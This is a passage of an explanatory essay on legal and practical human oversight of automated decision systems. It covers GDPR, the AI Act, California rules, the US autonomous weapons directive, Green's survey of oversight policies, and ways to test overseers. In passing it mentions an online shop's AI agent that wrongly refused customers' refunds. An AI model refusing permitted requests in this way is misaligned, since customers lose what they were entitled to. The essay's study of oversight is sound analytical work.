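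The word "solely" is the weak point, because a bank could employ someone to click "confirm" on every loan refusal and argue that a person had made the decisions. Official guidance is meant to prevent this. Green quotes a group of European data protection authorities who wanted oversight to be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture". The EDPS paper, which doesn't offer a legal interpretation, advises organisations to treat a system as automated whenever staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

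California's privacy regulator defined human involvement more exactly in rules it completed in 2025. For their involvement to count, a person must know how to interpret the software's output, review it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules don't require a business to involve a person, but if nobody meets these conditions, a business that uses the software for significant decisions, including hiring, must give people notice and other rights from January 2027.

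A second Californian law, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, does require a human decision. Since January 2025, health insurers in the state may not let software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or another qualified clinician has to decide, after considering the patient's history and circumstances. The ban targets refusals, which insurers would otherwise have the least financial reason to check. The online shop also had little financial reason to check its agent's refusals, because it gained when the agent wrongly refused a refund.

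The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. A commander can exercise judgment by choosing where, when and against what to use the weapon. The directive also calls for realistic testing and requires senior officials to approve most weapons that select targets by themselves, first before development and again before use.

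This flexibility exists partly because a person may be too slow to approve each shot at incoming rockets. By 2016, more than thirty countries had air, rocket or missile defences that could operate autonomously under human supervision, according to a count cited in *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023). But "appropriate" is vague enough to allow very different amounts of human involvement, so the directive's effect depends largely on how officials apply it.

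In 2019 the EU's expert group on AI had already said that human intervention in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable. Its guidelines include two other options, a human on the loop and a *human in command*. According to In Principle, the human in command oversees the system as a whole and decides when and how to use it, but does not necessarily monitor individual decisions.

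| Rule or guidance | Must a person approve each decision? |
|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems in general | No, but someone must be able to override and stop the system |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Yes, two people before anyone acts on a match, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person must take part in significant decisions, unless an exception applies |
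| Canada's directive on automated decisions | Yes, for federal decisions likely to have a high impact |
| California's health insurance law | Yes, before an insurer refuses, delays or changes care on medical grounds |
| California's privacy rules | No, but a business has extra duties if nobody does |
| Directive 3000.09 | No, but people must exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force |
| EU expert group, 2019 | No, and in many cases this may not be desirable |

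The rules that require human approval mostly concern a single decision about one person, which a reviewer can examine at a specific time. None of them requires a person to approve every step leading to that decision. For example, a clinician who reviews a denial of treatment doesn't need to have watched the software read the patient's file.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. They comprised 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American risk-scoring tools in criminal justice and child welfare. The policies take three approaches:

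- **No decisions by software alone.** Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does.
- **Human discretion.** Fourteen stress that a person must be free to depart from the software's advice.
- **Meaningful involvement.** Seven require more than a formality, but none of them defines "meaningful" precisely.

Green first argues that the evidence doesn't support any of these approaches. An organisation can evade a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a superficial human step. A right to human review after a decision helps only people who know about it and can wait for it.

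Discretion helps little if people use it badly. American judges often overrode risk scores that recommended release, and they were frequently harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. In London, police officers judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Policies on meaningful involvement often call for explanations of the software's advice, but in several experiments explanations made people trust wrong advice more.

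This evidence is strong for risk scores and similar predictions, but it doesn't show that people can never oversee an algorithm. Green also cites a study in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. These findings suggest that a legislature shouldn't assume oversight works unless it has evidence from the job in question.

The second criticism is that ineffective oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable and shifts blame to junior staff. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, and the companies behind the software also blamed the investigation. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. We can't tell from one arrest how many wrong matches detectives rejected, but Green is right that the people who chose such a system bear much of the responsibility.

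In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because there is no reason to use the score if it never changes a sentence, and if it does, the court needs to know that it is good enough.

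Green doesn't want governments to remove the people and let algorithms decide alone. The proposal, called *institutional oversight*, puts the burden on the agency in two stages:

1. **Justification.** The agency explains in writing why it should use the algorithm at all. It considers whether the use would be unjust even if the algorithm were accurate, how much discretion the decision needs, and how reliable the algorithm has proved. If people are to oversee it, the agency must show by experiment that they can. Researchers would test the arrangement on members of the public first and then on the staff who would do the job. The agency must also plan how to monitor oversight after adoption.
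2. **Public approval.** The agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body has to approve it before the agency may use the algorithm. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council's approval for surveillance technology.

Green would leave most of the work to the algorithm when a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is reliable, and warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse in such cases. When a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, Green would have people decide without it.

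The main advantage of this proposal is that an agency couldn't use an untested overseer to excuse a risky system. The process would be slow, so Green reserves it for high-stakes decisions. Companies could easily adopt the tests, but an online shop, for example, has no equivalent of a city council to approve its refund agent. The tests would need repeating because overseers' attention can decline over time.

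### Regulating the person and the machine together

Crootof and colleagues, three law professors who openly disagree about how useful AI is likely to be, reach a related conclusion. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after the idea that "men are better at" some tasks and "machines are better at" others. Lawmakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for a weakness in software, as if the strengths of the two would simply combine. But the combination can create problems that neither has alone.

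The Boeing 737 MAX, which EDPS uses as an example, shows how serious these problems can be. Boeing expected software to adjust the aircraft's stabiliser while the pilots dealt with unusual situations. The pilots had too little training and information about the software, and struggled to override it when it unexpectedly pushed the nose down. Two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, and a rule that only required a pilot in the cockpit would not have prevented either crash.

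Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to first decide what the person overseeing an AI system is meant to do. They distinguish nine roles, including correcting errors, protecting the dignity of the people affected, taking responsibility and slowing the process down. The choice of role affects how to judge success. For example, the share of errors a clerk catches is a measure of error correction, but it doesn't show whether a benefits claimant got the hearing that supporters of a right to a human decision want.

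Lawmakers should then regulate the whole arrangement, including the technology's design, the people who work with it and the organisation around them. The three authors draw lessons from the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, and treat the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example to avoid. The final Act addresses part of their concern by covering interfaces, training, authority and support, but Articles 14 and 26 set no minimum time per case and no maximum workload per overseer.

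An employment service in Poland shows that legal authority to override software does little to help people when working conditions discourage its use. From 2014 to 2019, the service used software to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Its advisers had the authority to override the software, but EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

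### Keeping the requirement and testing it

A legal duty of oversight is worth keeping even if many overseers are mediocre, because it can make a firm look for mistakes that cost the firm nothing. But if the law requires only that an overseer exist, the firm can choose the cheapest one. IAPP reports that companies often assume an organisation chart is enough to prove oversight.

The EDPS paper says organisations should keep human oversight but base its design on evidence, and should not treat oversight as an excuse for using a defective system. It recommends regular outside audits of whether staff have enough time, training and independence. It also cites Laux's proposal that organisations rotate overseers, test how well they perform and publish the results.

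Some official guidance that Green reviewed treats a decision as automated if people agree with the software too often. An employer could satisfy such a rule by having staff overturn decisions at random. One audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Such a high rate of agreement is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't by itself prove carelessness.

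Cases with known answers are a better test. At airports, software can insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and then show screeners whether they spotted them. The EDPS recommends such methods to keep overseers attentive. They also measure how often overseers catch threats, though mainly the kinds of threat the designers thought to include.

The same paper accepts that when a system makes very many decisions, a person may be able to review only a sample. It warns that harm may occur before the review and that errors outside the sample may go unnoticed. Organisations should therefore check more cases where the risk is high or the system is unsure, and make sure the sample includes every affected group.

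Langer and colleagues see testing as a central difficulty in enforcing the AI Act, because people oversee AI in too many different settings for one test to suit them all. A regulator could vary the proof it demands. For example, it might accept staff records and occasional samples from an organisation whose mistakes are easy to reverse, but require one that uses AI to refuse medical treatment to measure how often its overseers catch the AI's errors.
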